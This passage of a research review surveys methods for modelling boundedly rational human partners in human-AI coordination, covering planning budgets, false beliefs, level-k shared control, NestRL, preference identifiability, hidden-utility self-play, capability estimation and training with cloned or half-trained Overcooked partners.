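The Boltzmann policy distribution doesn't explain why a partner has a habit. It only treats some policies as less good than others. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) instead models one cause of error, that people stop planning too soon. In the paper's example, a player in a maze with two rewards goes for the better one when the route to it is easy to find. In a second maze, the route takes more searching but isn't any longer, and the player settles for the other reward. Boltzmann rationality predicts the same behaviour in both mazes, because its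 predictions depend on how good an action is but not on how hard that is to work out.

In their model, each person has a budget $b$ of planning steps, which can change from one decision to the next. If $\pi_b$ is the policy produced by planning for $b$ steps, the prediction for person $i$ is

$$P_i(a \mid s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\, \pi_b(a \mid s),$$

where $p_i(b)$ is how often that person uses each budget. To estimate it, the program runs a planning algorithm on each recorded situation, notes which actions the algorithm would favour if it stopped after one step, two steps and so on, and finds the mixture of stopping points that best matches what the person did. This is affordable if the algorithm can stop at any time and still give a usable answer, because a single run of 20 steps also provides the answers for the 19 shorter budgets.

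Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on five simulated maze players who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. It predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for Boltzmann rationality, and recovered their budgets almost perfectly. The fitted Boltzmann model showed no significant differences between the five players. This was an easy test, though, because the simulated players planned exactly as the model assumes.

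The advantage was much smaller on data from real people. In 46,994 rounds of a game, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch could also pass for purple. The budget here is the number of steps of such reasoning the speaker does. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, the model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and a Boltzmann version 83.9%. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, it predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for an existing method that varies how the search explores rather than how long it runs.

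The estimated budgets are probably more useful than these small gains in accuracy. The budgets were larger for stronger chess players, for games against stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. The weakest speakers seemed not to reason about the listener at all. An agent that knows its partner plans only three steps ahead can give a hint at the start of a long route, where it will help most. But the model needs the right planning algorithm, and extra planning wouldn't help someone who has misunderstood how the kitchen works.

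### Errors from false beliefs

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* deals with that misunderstanding. It keeps the Boltzmann formula but calculates the value of each action from what the person believes will happen:

$$Q_{\hat T}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\hat T}(s')\right].$$

Here $\hat T$ is the person's belief about which situation $s'$ will follow an action, $R$ is the immediate reward, $V_{\hat T}$ is the value they expect from then on, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a cook wrongly believes that the pot is full, so an onion seems worth 0 and a dish 6. At $\beta = 1$, they fetch the dish 99.8% of the time, although the onion is really worth 8. A false belief can therefore produce an error that is frequent and consistent, which ordinary Boltzmann noise cannot do.

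Recordings show what people did, but not what they expected to happen. The algorithm starts with recordings of people doing several tasks with known goals. It then adjusts the value of each action in each task, along with a single set of beliefs shared by all the tasks, to make the recorded actions likely. It applies a penalty whenever the values don't follow from the beliefs. One task isn't enough, because any behaviour would make sense if the person thought every action led straight to the goal. That explanation stops working when the same beliefs have to fit several goals. The algorithm can also favour beliefs close to the real rules.

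Twelve people took part in the main test, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The nine landing sites served as nine tasks. The program estimated that people were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then worked out where each player expected a control to take the craft, and chose the control that would actually take it there. With this help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less, and both differences were statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

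This shows that the estimated beliefs were useful, but not that people held them. The paper notes that people might know the real physics and plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. Slow reactions might also make someone appear to be playing a slower game. The method assumes that beliefs stay the same, which is reasonable for someone with some practice but not for a beginner who is learning quickly. In tasks with continuous movement, it estimated at most seven features of those beliefs.

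### Estimating a person's level during a task

More recent work returns to level-k reasoning, with the aim of estimating a person's level while they act. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) consider tasks in which a person and a robot move the same object at the same time. In one simulation, the person pushes the end of a robot arm while the robot drives its joints.

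Before the task begins, the program builds a set of possible human policies. The first simulated human ignores the robot and does the task alone, which is a suitable level 0 for a kitchen. The program computes the robot's best response to that human, then a human's best response to that robot, alternating until it has five human policies. Most people in the guessing experiments took only one or two steps, so five should be more than enough.

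During the task, the robot repeatedly compares how the object moved with how it would have moved under each human policy. If $\rho_{j,t}$ is the prediction error of policy $j$ in interval $t$, the robot keeps a running total

$$E_{j,t} = \lambda E_{j,t-1} + \rho_{j,t}$$

and turns the totals into probabilities:

$$p_{j,t} = \frac{e^{-\kappa E_{j,t}}}{\sum_i e^{-\kappa E_{i,t}}}.$$

The number $\kappa$ controls how sharply the robot favours the best-fitting policy, and a $\lambda$ below 1 makes old evidence count for less. The robot then uses all five probabilities to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. For the simple cost functions in these simulations, this calculation needs only the probability-weighted average of the five predicted human actions, so it is quick.

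Ascencio Trejo and colleagues used no human participants. They simulated the human by mixing the same five policies that the robot was choosing between. In a standard control problem, the estimated mixture came close to the true one within eight seconds. For the robot arm, the estimate was less accurate even after a minute, though it identified the most common level. In the control problem, the robot's total cost was 40% lower than when it responded only to the most likely level, and about 28% lower than when it averaged its stored responses to all the levels.

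Most of that saving came from the robot, whose control effort was 26, compared with 182 when it responded to the most likely level. The human's effort rose from 65 to 68. That might suit a factory but not rehabilitation, where the person may tire easily. The comparison also used only one starting position. Both simulations set $\lambda$ to 1, so the robot never discounted old evidence, and they therefore provide little evidence about how it would handle a person whose way of reasoning changes during the task.

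### Partners who adapt back

A partner who watches the agent and changes plans in response is still hard to represent with a fixed list of policies. The agent's actions affect what such a partner does next, so the agent should consider what each action will lead the partner to expect.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, describe this with a framework called an interactive partially observable Markov decision process. In an ordinary decision process, the agent keeps track of the state of the world, $S$. Here it keeps track of

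$$S \times M,$$

a combination of the state of the world and a model from the set $M$ of possible partners. Each model includes the partner's own beliefs about the agent. At level 2, the agent reasons about a partner who is reasoning about a level-0 agent. Updating all these beliefs exactly would take too much computation, so NestRL trains a network to do something similar:

1. The designers write three simple level-0 agents, each of which always makes one particular salad.
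2. They train level-1 partners to work with these agents. A level-1 partner doesn't know which salad its teammate will make, so it learns to watch and follow.
3. They stop training the level-1 partners and train a level-2 agent to work with ten of them. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, summarizes how the current partner has behaved over up to five attempts.

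The kitchen is a version of Overcooked in which each salad needs one ingredient from each cook. The level-1 partners usually waited, choosing a salad after their teammate in 85.5% of games. If both cooks waited, they could run out of time. The level-2 agent learned to choose first, and did so in 79.6% of games with new level-1 partners.

Training one level at a time should also keep agents from developing arbitrary signals that only their training partners understand. Biswas and colleagues prove this for cases where the level-0 agents use no such signals, earlier levels stay fixed while the next one trains, and each new agent finds a policy that works perfectly with every partner in its training group. Real training only approximates the last condition. Still, the success rate of agents trained level by level dropped by only 5 to 28 percentage points with new partners, while that of agents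 that learned together fell from 100% with their own partners to about 19% with others.

With new partners who adapt, the NestRL agent succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with the fixed level-0 agents. Biswas and colleagues also retrained five existing methods with adaptive partners, which raised their success rates from 35–56% to 68–92%. Three of them then did better than NestRL's own network, though one was ahead by only a percentage point. This suggests that the choice of training partners matters more than the design of the network.

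In a harder kitchen, each partner could make only two of six salads. NestRL often picked up one ingredient and waited to see how the partner reacted, and it succeeded 77% of the time. The existing methods succeeded between 28% and 41% of the time, though Biswas and colleagues didn't report results for them with adaptive training in this kitchen. They also tested the language model GPT-6.1, with no training for the task. It succeeded 89% of the time when partners could make everything, slightly more often than NestRL, but only 33% of the time when they couldn't.

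Twenty-five human participants each played ten games with NestRL and ten with PACE, the best of the existing methods when trained with fixed partners. The teams delivered the salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). Results with NestRL improved over the five games of a round, while those with PACE stayed roughly flat. Participants rated NestRL more adaptive, at 4.42 out of 7 against 2.56 for PACE. The study didn't include PACE retrained with adaptive partners, which had done about as well as NestRL in simulation, and it used only the easier kitchen.

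NestRL's partners have limited insight into their teammate but are otherwise competent. They don't press wrong keys, forget steps or believe that a full pot is empty. The results support training with partners who adapt, but they don't show how well the agent would work with someone who adapts badly. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may not reason about each other's reasoning at all when they adapt.

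### What the models cost

Some of these models need recordings of people, while others replace the recordings with assumptions and a lot of simulation.

| Model | What the designer must supply | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | The reward, and some choices from which to estimate $\beta$ | Working out the value of each action |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | The reward; it learns about the partner during the task | About 50 million simulated steps, then 50,000 simulated games |
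| Latent inference budgets | Recorded behaviour and a suitable planning algorithm | Running the planner on every recorded situation |
| False beliefs | Recordings from several tasks with known goals | Fitting the values for every task and one set of beliefs together |
| Level-k shared control | The shared cost and the equations of motion | Ten policies in advance, then five short simulations per interval |
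| NestRL | Simple level-0 agents that cover the main ways to do the task | A training run for each level-1 partner, then one for the agent |

The amount of recorded data varies widely. For chess, Jacob and colleagues used about 6 million moves to train the underlying player and another 75,000 to estimate the budgets. The spacecraft study needed only 12 people because it estimated few features of their beliefs. Laidlaw and Dragan's method doesn't require collecting data in advance, but they found its training prone to instability.

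### When the model is wrong

Suppose a cook has fetched a dish five times in a row while the pot still needed an onion. An agent that assumes Boltzmann rationality would treat this as bad luck and keep expecting the cook to fetch the onion. An agent that uses the policy distribution would expect a sixth dish and fetch the onion itself. If the agent assumes the cook has a limited planning budget, it would give an early reminder, and if it assumes a false belief, it would show the cook that the pot isn't full. If the cook is waiting to see what the agent does, the agent should choose a job first. The agent can't tell from five identical trips which explanation is right, and some of these responses would waste time or annoy the cook.

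A wrong model can also lead an agent to misread what someone wants. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* shows this in a simulation of a person with false beliefs about the world. A standard method for learning goals from behaviour failed when it assumed the person's beliefs were correct, but recovered the goals when it used estimates of those beliefs. Learning the goals and beliefs together worked better than guessing, but much worse than first learning the beliefs from tasks with known goals.

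An agent also may not notice that its model is wrong. In the level-k method, the probabilities always add up to 1, even if none of the policies resembles the person. With $\kappa = 1.2$ and only two policies, total errors of 0 and 2 give the better one a probability of 92%. Errors of 10 and 12 give the same 92%, although both policies now predict badly. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues point out that their method can't identify behaviour outside its set of policies. A simple safeguard would be to check the size of the errors as well as the probabilities, and to rely less on the estimate when every policy fits poorly.

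The agent would learn more by changing the situation than by watching a sixth trip. If the cook fetches the onion once the agent has shown them the pot, a false belief is the likely explanation. If they fetch it when the task is only one step from the end, they probably weren't planning far enough ahead. If they never touch an onion in any situation, they may be unable to. None of these models allows for that inability, except in NestRL's harder kitchen.

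## Can an agent tell what a partner cannot do from what the partner does not want?

A cook who never touches an onion may be unable to carry one or may just dislike onions. The cook makes the same trips around the kitchen in either case. But if the next kitchen has only onions, only the cook who dislikes them can make soup, so an agent planning for that kitchen needs to know which explanation is right.

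Watching a partner for longer can help an agent rule out chance, but not tell inability from refusal. Suppose an agent starts with an 80% belief that the cook can carry onions and doesn't mind them, a 10% belief that the cook can't and a 10% belief that the cook refuses to. A cook who doesn't mind onions would still avoid them in half of all games by chance. After five games without onions, the weight on the cook being able and willing falls to $0.8 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.025$, while inability and refusal each stay at 0.1. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of 11%, 44% and 44%. Five hundred more games without onions would rule out chance but leave inability and refusal equally likely.

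### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which records what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. If $\pi$ is the person's policy, any pair with

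$$p(R) = \pi$$

explains it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further watching can't help. Every reward function still fits, because some planner ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. Whatever the agent then does, at least one of these reward functions makes its loss half as large as the worst possible loss, or larger.

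The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they find three absurd explanations that are very simple:

- The person wants nothing and follows $\pi$ anyway.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever $\pi$ prescribes.
- The person hates doing what $\pi$ prescribes and always makes the worst possible choice.

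A program that produces $\pi$ needs only a few more lines to produce any of these. The sensible explanation also has an opposite. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ does with $-R$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A cook who wants to make soup and usually succeeds behaves exactly like a cook who wants to prevent soup and usually fails. Programs describing the two cooks differ by little more than two minus signs, so a preference for simpler programs gives an agent almost no reason to choose one description over the other.

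Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that it must include the exact size of every bias, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating wants from mistakes. These reasons are weaker than the proofs. Human behaviour is complicated, so a complicated explanation could still be the shortest way to produce it. The argument about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture.

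They conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People presumably share many of these, since they often agree about each other's motives. Evidence about how a person reached a decision could also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. If she judged the hands by the odds, she probably wants the money. If she took Bob's confidence as a sign that he had an even better hand, she may want to flatter him by losing. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's records of what players looked up before guessing are evidence of this kind, though an agent in a kitchen would rarely have such detailed records.

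### Adding assumptions and data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's planner with only a few added assumptions. They assumed that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. The opposite explanation can also hold across every task, so they needed another assumption to rule it out. In one version, they gave the program the goals of some tasks, as in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* In another, they started by assuming that the person was close to optimal.

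Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner and tested it on simulated players moving around a grid with seven rewards or penalties. Some players planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged risks or handled nearby temptations badly. Each type also had a version that made random errors. The score was the reward an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum.

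With some goals known, the method averaged 89.5%. With no known goals but a near-optimal starting point, it averaged 86.4%. The same network averaged 79.7% when it assumed Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% when it assumed perfect play. With neither known goals nor a near-optimal starting point, the method averaged only 2.6%, yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. For the perfect player, it predicted 72% of moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. It predicted moves well while inferring almost nothing useful about what the player wanted, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

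Shah and colleagues' full results are more favourable to learning than their pessimism about their method suggests. They were pessimistic because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. For players without random errors, an exact planner averaged 96% and the network trained with known goals averaged 87%. For players with random errors, however, the exact planner fell to 48% and the network scored 92%. All the players were simulated, and each method saw 8,000 demonstrations, far more than a new partner could provide.

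A partner's mistakes can even help reveal what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more. An agent can infer the preference from this choice only if it knows the person is overoptimistic.

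Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine what happens when such background knowledge is wrong. They work out which differences between real and assumed behaviour lead to false conclusions about a person's goals, and they expect some error in any realistic model of human behaviour. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic. In the kitchen, an agent that wrongly believes the cook could have carried the onion will conclude that the cook didn't want to.

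### The cook who wants tomatoes

An agent can sometimes work well with a partner without knowing why they behave as they do. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built an Overcooked kitchen that accepts soups of three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are far away, so onion soup earns points faster. They trained an agent by fictitious co-play, in which it practises with a varied group of self-play partners. Every partner in the group had learned to make only onion soup, and the agent learned to do the same. When a new partner started a tomato soup, the agent added onions to the pot. Mixed soup earns no points, so the agent spoiled a workable plan by acting as if its partner wanted the fastest one.

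Their remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives some of the practice partners private preferences:

1. List events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and give each a random weight. A partner's hidden reward is then $R_w = w^\top \phi$, where $\phi$ records which events have just happened and $w$ contains the weights.
2. Train each partner to maximize its hidden reward while a teammate maximizes the real score.
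3. Remove partners that behave too much alike, and fill half of the group with partners that pursue the real score.
4. Train the final agent with partners drawn at random from the group. The agent has to work out from their behaviour how to help.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. The same ambiguity was a problem for Armstrong and Mindermann, but here it is useful, because a partner who hates onions and one who can't carry them may behave identically in this kitchen, so practising with either prepares the agent for both. The proof doesn't cover partners who change in response to the agent. Also, a random search over a short list of events will miss many possible preferences.

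When paired with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the new agent averaged 277.9 points, while three agents trained without hidden preferences averaged between 15.6 and 23.3. The gap was much smaller when the partner also delivered soup, with the new agent scoring 234.6 and the others 164.8 to 180.4. When paired with models trained on human play in onion-only kitchens, the new agent did about as well as the best alternative or slightly better.

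Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 people and divided them among five kitchens. The participants first explored the game freely, and preferred the new agent to the three other agents. They then tried to score as highly as possible. In the tomato kitchen, the new agent put an average of 0.21 wrong ingredients into pots that already held tomatoes, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. It also added an average of 1.41 correct tomatoes, while the others added none. With people who made onion soup, all four agents scored about the same. In a second kitchen with both ingredients, the new agent's teams averaged 382.5 points and the others 317 to 324, largely because the new agent used a pot that the others neglected.

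These agents learn to follow a partner's habits in a particular kitchen. They don't keep a separate record of what the partner can do, which they would need to plan an unfamiliar task with the same person.

### Estimating capability when the goal is known

Tisnikar and colleagues designed their method, CE-CM, to build that record. To separate inability from unwillingness, the method assumes that the agent already knows the shared goal and the partner's preferences, which leaves the partner's capability as the main unknown.

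Their yes-or-no list of $D$ capabilities is a vector $c \in \{0,1\}^D$, and a joint action that needs a missing capability leaves the situation unchanged:

$$T(s' = s \mid s, a, c) = 1.$$

The model doesn't delete the action entirely, because the partner may still be able to do it elsewhere. For example, someone may be able to pick up a plate in the kitchen but not in the study.

After each task, the agent updates its estimate and plans the next one:

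1. It draws 500 possible capability vectors at random.
2. For each vector, it simulates how the team would have done the task if the partner had exactly those capabilities.
3. It compares the simulated sequence of situations with what happened, and keeps the vector if the difference is below a fixed threshold.
4. It pools the vectors it has kept from all tasks so far. If more than half of them include a capability, it concludes that the partner has it.
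5. It plans the next task for both partners using this estimate, but carries out only its own part.

The first test was a simulated household with 20 capabilities, where a robot and a person put away crockery, a toothbrush and a blanket. Preferences were represented as penalties, with higher penalties for less preferred actions. Handling a plate had a penalty of 1 for the person and 4 for the robot, so a person who left a plate to the robot probably couldn't handle it. Moving the blanket had a penalty of 1 for either of them, so the robot could infer much less if the person left it. If these penalties had been wrong, the robot could have mistaken a dislike of washing up for being unable to do it.

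The simulated person knew what both partners could do and overruled the robot whenever its action conflicted with the person's plan. At first, the person corrected about 75% of the robot's actions. After five tasks, the person corrected less than 30% if they could do everything except put objects down in the bedroom and living room, and less than 5% if they could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. Some of the remaining corrections concerned only the order of the work.

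Tisnikar and colleagues compared CE-CM with two simpler rules. An optimistic robot assumed that the person could do everything and never revised that assumption. A pessimistic robot assumed the person had a capability only after seeing them use it. CE-CM's estimates were almost entirely correct within five tasks, while the pessimistic robot learned more slowly. The pessimistic rule is safe when a failed action would have serious consequences, but it treats every untried action as impossible for the person. If the robot takes over those actions, it may never see evidence that the person can do them. It also never removes a capability from its list, so it wouldn't detect that the person had lost one, for example after a back injury. In a separate simulation where the partner's capabilities changed after five tasks, CE-CM adjusted to the new ones.

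### When people choose a different plan

CE-CM was less successful in Overcooked, where many plans are about equally good. The agent gave its simulated partners fewer impossible jobs, but the share of corrected actions hardly changed for two of the three types of partner. The agent had a roughly accurate estimate of what its partner could do, but couldn't predict which of the possible plans the partner would choose. Tisnikar and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of modelling capability alone, and suggest estimating preferences as well.

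The same problem can also make the capability estimates wrong. If a person takes an unexpected but sensible route, CE-CM's single simulated plan won't match it, and the agent may reject the correct capability vector. A second version, CE-CM-Div, simulates up to 50 varied plans for each vector and keeps the vector if any of them is close enough to the person's route.

Tisnikar and colleagues tested both versions on their 225 recorded games, five from each of 15 participants under each of three sets of restrictions imposed by the game. They measured error by the Hamming distance, which here is the share of the ten capabilities that the estimate gets wrong. The last column below shows the error of assuming that the person can do everything, which follows from the number of capabilities each set removes.

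| What the person could not do | CE-CM | CE-CM-Div | Assuming full capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.20, or 0.40 if the two knives count |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Considering many plans was clearly better than considering one. CE-CM usually kept fewer than ten vectors per task and often had nothing to learn from, whereas CE-CM-Div had kept between 120 and 175 after five tasks. But CE-CM-Div was hardly more accurate than the optimistic assumption, which needs no data. The Hamming distance also counts all errors equally, even though wrongly deciding that someone can't chop takes a job away from them, while wrongly deciding that they can may leave the job undone.

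The agent made these estimates from recordings of people playing with an assistant that didn't adapt. Nobody played with an agent that used the estimates, so the study doesn't show whether they would improve teamwork with people.

The rule for keeping a vector is a likely difficulty because it tests only whether a partner with those capabilities could have behaved as the person did, not how likely that behavior was. A fully capable partner could follow any plan that a restricted partner could, including one that avoids every onion. With enough simulated plans, full capability would therefore be hard to rule out.

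### Clues from a teammate

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities instead. In its simulations, a robot watches two others carry an object together. One of them has a hidden physical limit, such as a joint that turns slowly. The observer then replaces the limited robot's partner, and the two have to carry an object around obstacles.

The limited robot's movements may look normal if its teammate is compensating for it, but the compensation is itself a clue. For each possible limit $c$, the observer calculates how likely both robots' actions would have been:

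$$S(c) = \sum_t \log \rho_c(a_t^D, a_t^P \mid s_t).$$

Here $a_t^P$ is the limited robot's action at step $t$, $a_t^D$ is its teammate's, and $\rho_c$ is the probability of that pair of actions if the limit is $c$. The full method also includes uncertainty about how consistently the robots choose good actions, which this formula leaves out. An explanation gets a lower score if it makes many other actions as likely as the ones observed, so if a robot repeatedly avoids a useful movement, it becomes unlikely that the robot is able to make it.

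After eight demonstrations with two fixed robot arms, the error was 0.019. It was 0.043 when the observer ignored the teammate's actions and 0.074 with CE-CM-Div. The better estimates also led to better teamwork on the new tasks:

| Information available to the new partner | Rod in two dimensions | Fixed arms | Arms on moving bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True limits | 96% | 89% | 70% |
| Limits estimated from both robots | 93% | 85% | 63% |
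| Limits estimated by CE-CM-Div | 56% | 44% | 37% |
| No information about limits | 52% | 0% | 26% |

Behaviour cloning failed on every task with obstacles. The comparison with CE-CM-Div is somewhat unfair, because Tisnikar and colleagues designed that method for choosing actions such as chopping or delivering, not for moving individual joints.

Ye and colleagues gave the observer the robots' goals, the correct model of how they choose actions and a complete list of possible limits. The study simulated only robots, which had no reason to avoid a movement they could make. A person who can raise an arm but finds it painful might move the same way as someone who can't raise it. The method would then record a physical limit, so the agent wouldn't expect the person to raise that arm even to stop the object from falling.

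## How are agents trained to work with fallible partners?

An agent needs time to learn a partner's limits, but it may have to be useful right away. Designers therefore usually train it with imperfect partners before it works with people. These practice partners can be agents that imitate recorded human play, simulated agents that haven't finished learning, or agents with human limits built in.

### Practising with a copy of human players

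In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested copied partners in five Overcooked kitchens, each of which makes coordination hard in its own way:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, and cooks who go round it in opposite directions block each other.
- In Forced Coordination, the cooks are in separate areas and neither can serve a soup alone.
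- In Counter Circuit, the cooks can carry onions the long way round, but passing them over a counter is faster.

The training data came from recordings of pairs of people playing online. Removing incomplete games, and any in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. This gave agents more competent play to copy, but it also excluded the weakest partners they could have learned from.

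The designers used behaviour cloning to train a practice partner on half of the recordings and a human proxy, a model that stands in for people in tests, on the other half. Both models sometimes got stuck repeating a useless action, so the designers made them move at random after three steps in the same place. Most of the models played about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but were much weaker in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

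Carroll and colleagues then trained three kinds of agent by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from the points it earns. The first trained by self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner. The second trained in a population of three agents, where an altered copy of the best occasionally replaced the worst. The third trained with the cloned human model. In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent human model from the start let the model do all the work and never learned to cook well. Carroll and colleagues solved this by starting the agent in self-play and phasing in the human model.

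The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled even to match the score of a cloned human in the same role. The agent trained with the cloned human did better, and came closer to the score of one trained with the proxy itself. The proxy's play therefore doesn't fully explain the low scores, since other agents scored higher with it. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, for example, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there while its partner filled the other one.

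### A weaker effect with real people

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the cloned human scored highest in three kitchens and about matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01), but its lead was smaller than in simulation.

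These figures leave out 41 games. Some were broken, and in many others people ignored the cooking and got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = .06).

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap shrank because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving counter, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In Coordination Ring, it kept colliding with them until they gave way. The proxy could not make up for the agent's faults like this. The agent trained with the cloned human needed less of this help because it could either lead or follow. It kept to the shorter path when fetching a soup, but usually followed the person's direction around the ring when carrying onions. However, its training partner never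 adapted to it, so it could not learn that people would.

The same cloned human was far less useful to a planning agent, which searched for the best sequence of actions given a prediction of its partner's moves. Carroll and colleagues could run this planner in only two of the kitchens. It did well when it had the proxy's exact policy. When it used the cloned human to predict the proxy's moves, the two cooks often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. The researchers had removed all randomness from both players to keep the search manageable, so nothing could break the loop. The result probably exaggerates the harm from a slightly wrong model, but it shows that an agent that relies on exact predictions can fail in situations that an agent trained over many games can handle.

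### Practising with half-trained partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did without recordings of people for training. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 self-play agents separately, each from a different random start, so that they can settle on different conventions. Keep three versions of each: untrained, half-trained (earning about half of its final score) and fully trained.
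2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from them. The partners can't change, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

The early versions cost nothing extra, because every agent passes through them on its way to being fully trained. They turned out to be essential:

| Test partner | Deliveries after training with all versions | Deliveries after training with fully trained partners only |
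|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Adding more partners helped much less. When the new agent trained with four self-play agents instead of 32, each still in three versions, it made 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy, compared with 10.8 when it trained with 128.

In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent made more deliveries than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that trained together, or an agent trained with a cloned human (p < .001 for each). People also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the agent trained with a cloned human was only narrowly significant (p = .047). The agent trained with a cloned human may have been at a disadvantage, because Strouse and colleagues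 had less human data per kitchen than Carroll and colleagues.

The new agent also suited the way people play. People moved rarely and used both pots about equally. The agent used both pots too, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that some partners would move around them, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

### Does a half-trained network err as a person does?

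Strouse and colleagues defined "half-trained" by score, which reveals little about the kind of mistakes a partner makes. A network could earn half the points by filling pots reliably but rarely serving the soup. A person who has read the instructions knows that soups need serving, but may fumble with the keys. The person will also improve within a few minutes, whereas the frozen network won't learn from one game to the next.

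There is some indirect evidence that networks early in training resemble inexperienced people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* trained a classifier to predict from an agent's internal state whether its partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training. In games with real people, the players it placed in the late stage reported the most experience of Overcooked on average, though the relationship was weak. The resemblance may only be slow progress, however, which would produce this result even if the two groups made quite different mistakes.

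An agent can benefit from training with these partners even if their mistakes aren't realistic. After enough games with a cook who does nothing useful, it learns to finish the soup alone, which works whether the cook is confused, distracted or slow. Carroll and colleagues had already suggested that individual human models could be inaccurate as long as together they covered the range of human behaviour.

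However, this approach works only if the agent can make some progress despite its partner. Simmons and colleagues found this when they adapted fictitious co-play to their spacecraft landing task. When an untrained partner controlled the side thrusters, the craft crashed repeatedly and the agent controlling the main engine learned nothing, so the researchers had to use partners that were at least a third of the way through training.

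### Partners with human reaction times

Simmons and colleagues object that an under-trained network's quirks differ from a person's. Their practice partners, described in October 2026, learn the landing task properly but with the human delays and perceptual thresholds given earlier. Each key press lasts at least 80 milliseconds. The delays vary between presses, with an occasional long one to represent a lapse of attention. When the craft's speed or tilt changes too little to notice, the partner keeps acting on the old value until the total change passes the threshold.

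In an informal pilot, 20 people from the researchers' department and their colleagues, all new to the game, each played ten landings alone. The researchers then ran 45 constrained and 45 unconstrained agents from the same starting positions. They described every player by 22 features, such as how long and how often it pressed each control, and compared the groups by their energy distance:

$$D = 2\bar d_{12} - \bar d_{11} - \bar d_{22}.$$

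Here $\bar d_{12}$ is the average difference between a player from one group and a player from the other, while $\bar d_{11}$ and $\bar d_{22}$ are the average differences between two players from the same group. Subtracting the last two terms accounts for the variation within each group. The constrained agents were closer to the human players than the unconstrained agents were, with a distance of 4.12 compared with 7.41. They were still easy to tell from people, since two random halves of the human group were about 1.19 apart, with a 95% range of 0.57 to 3.03.

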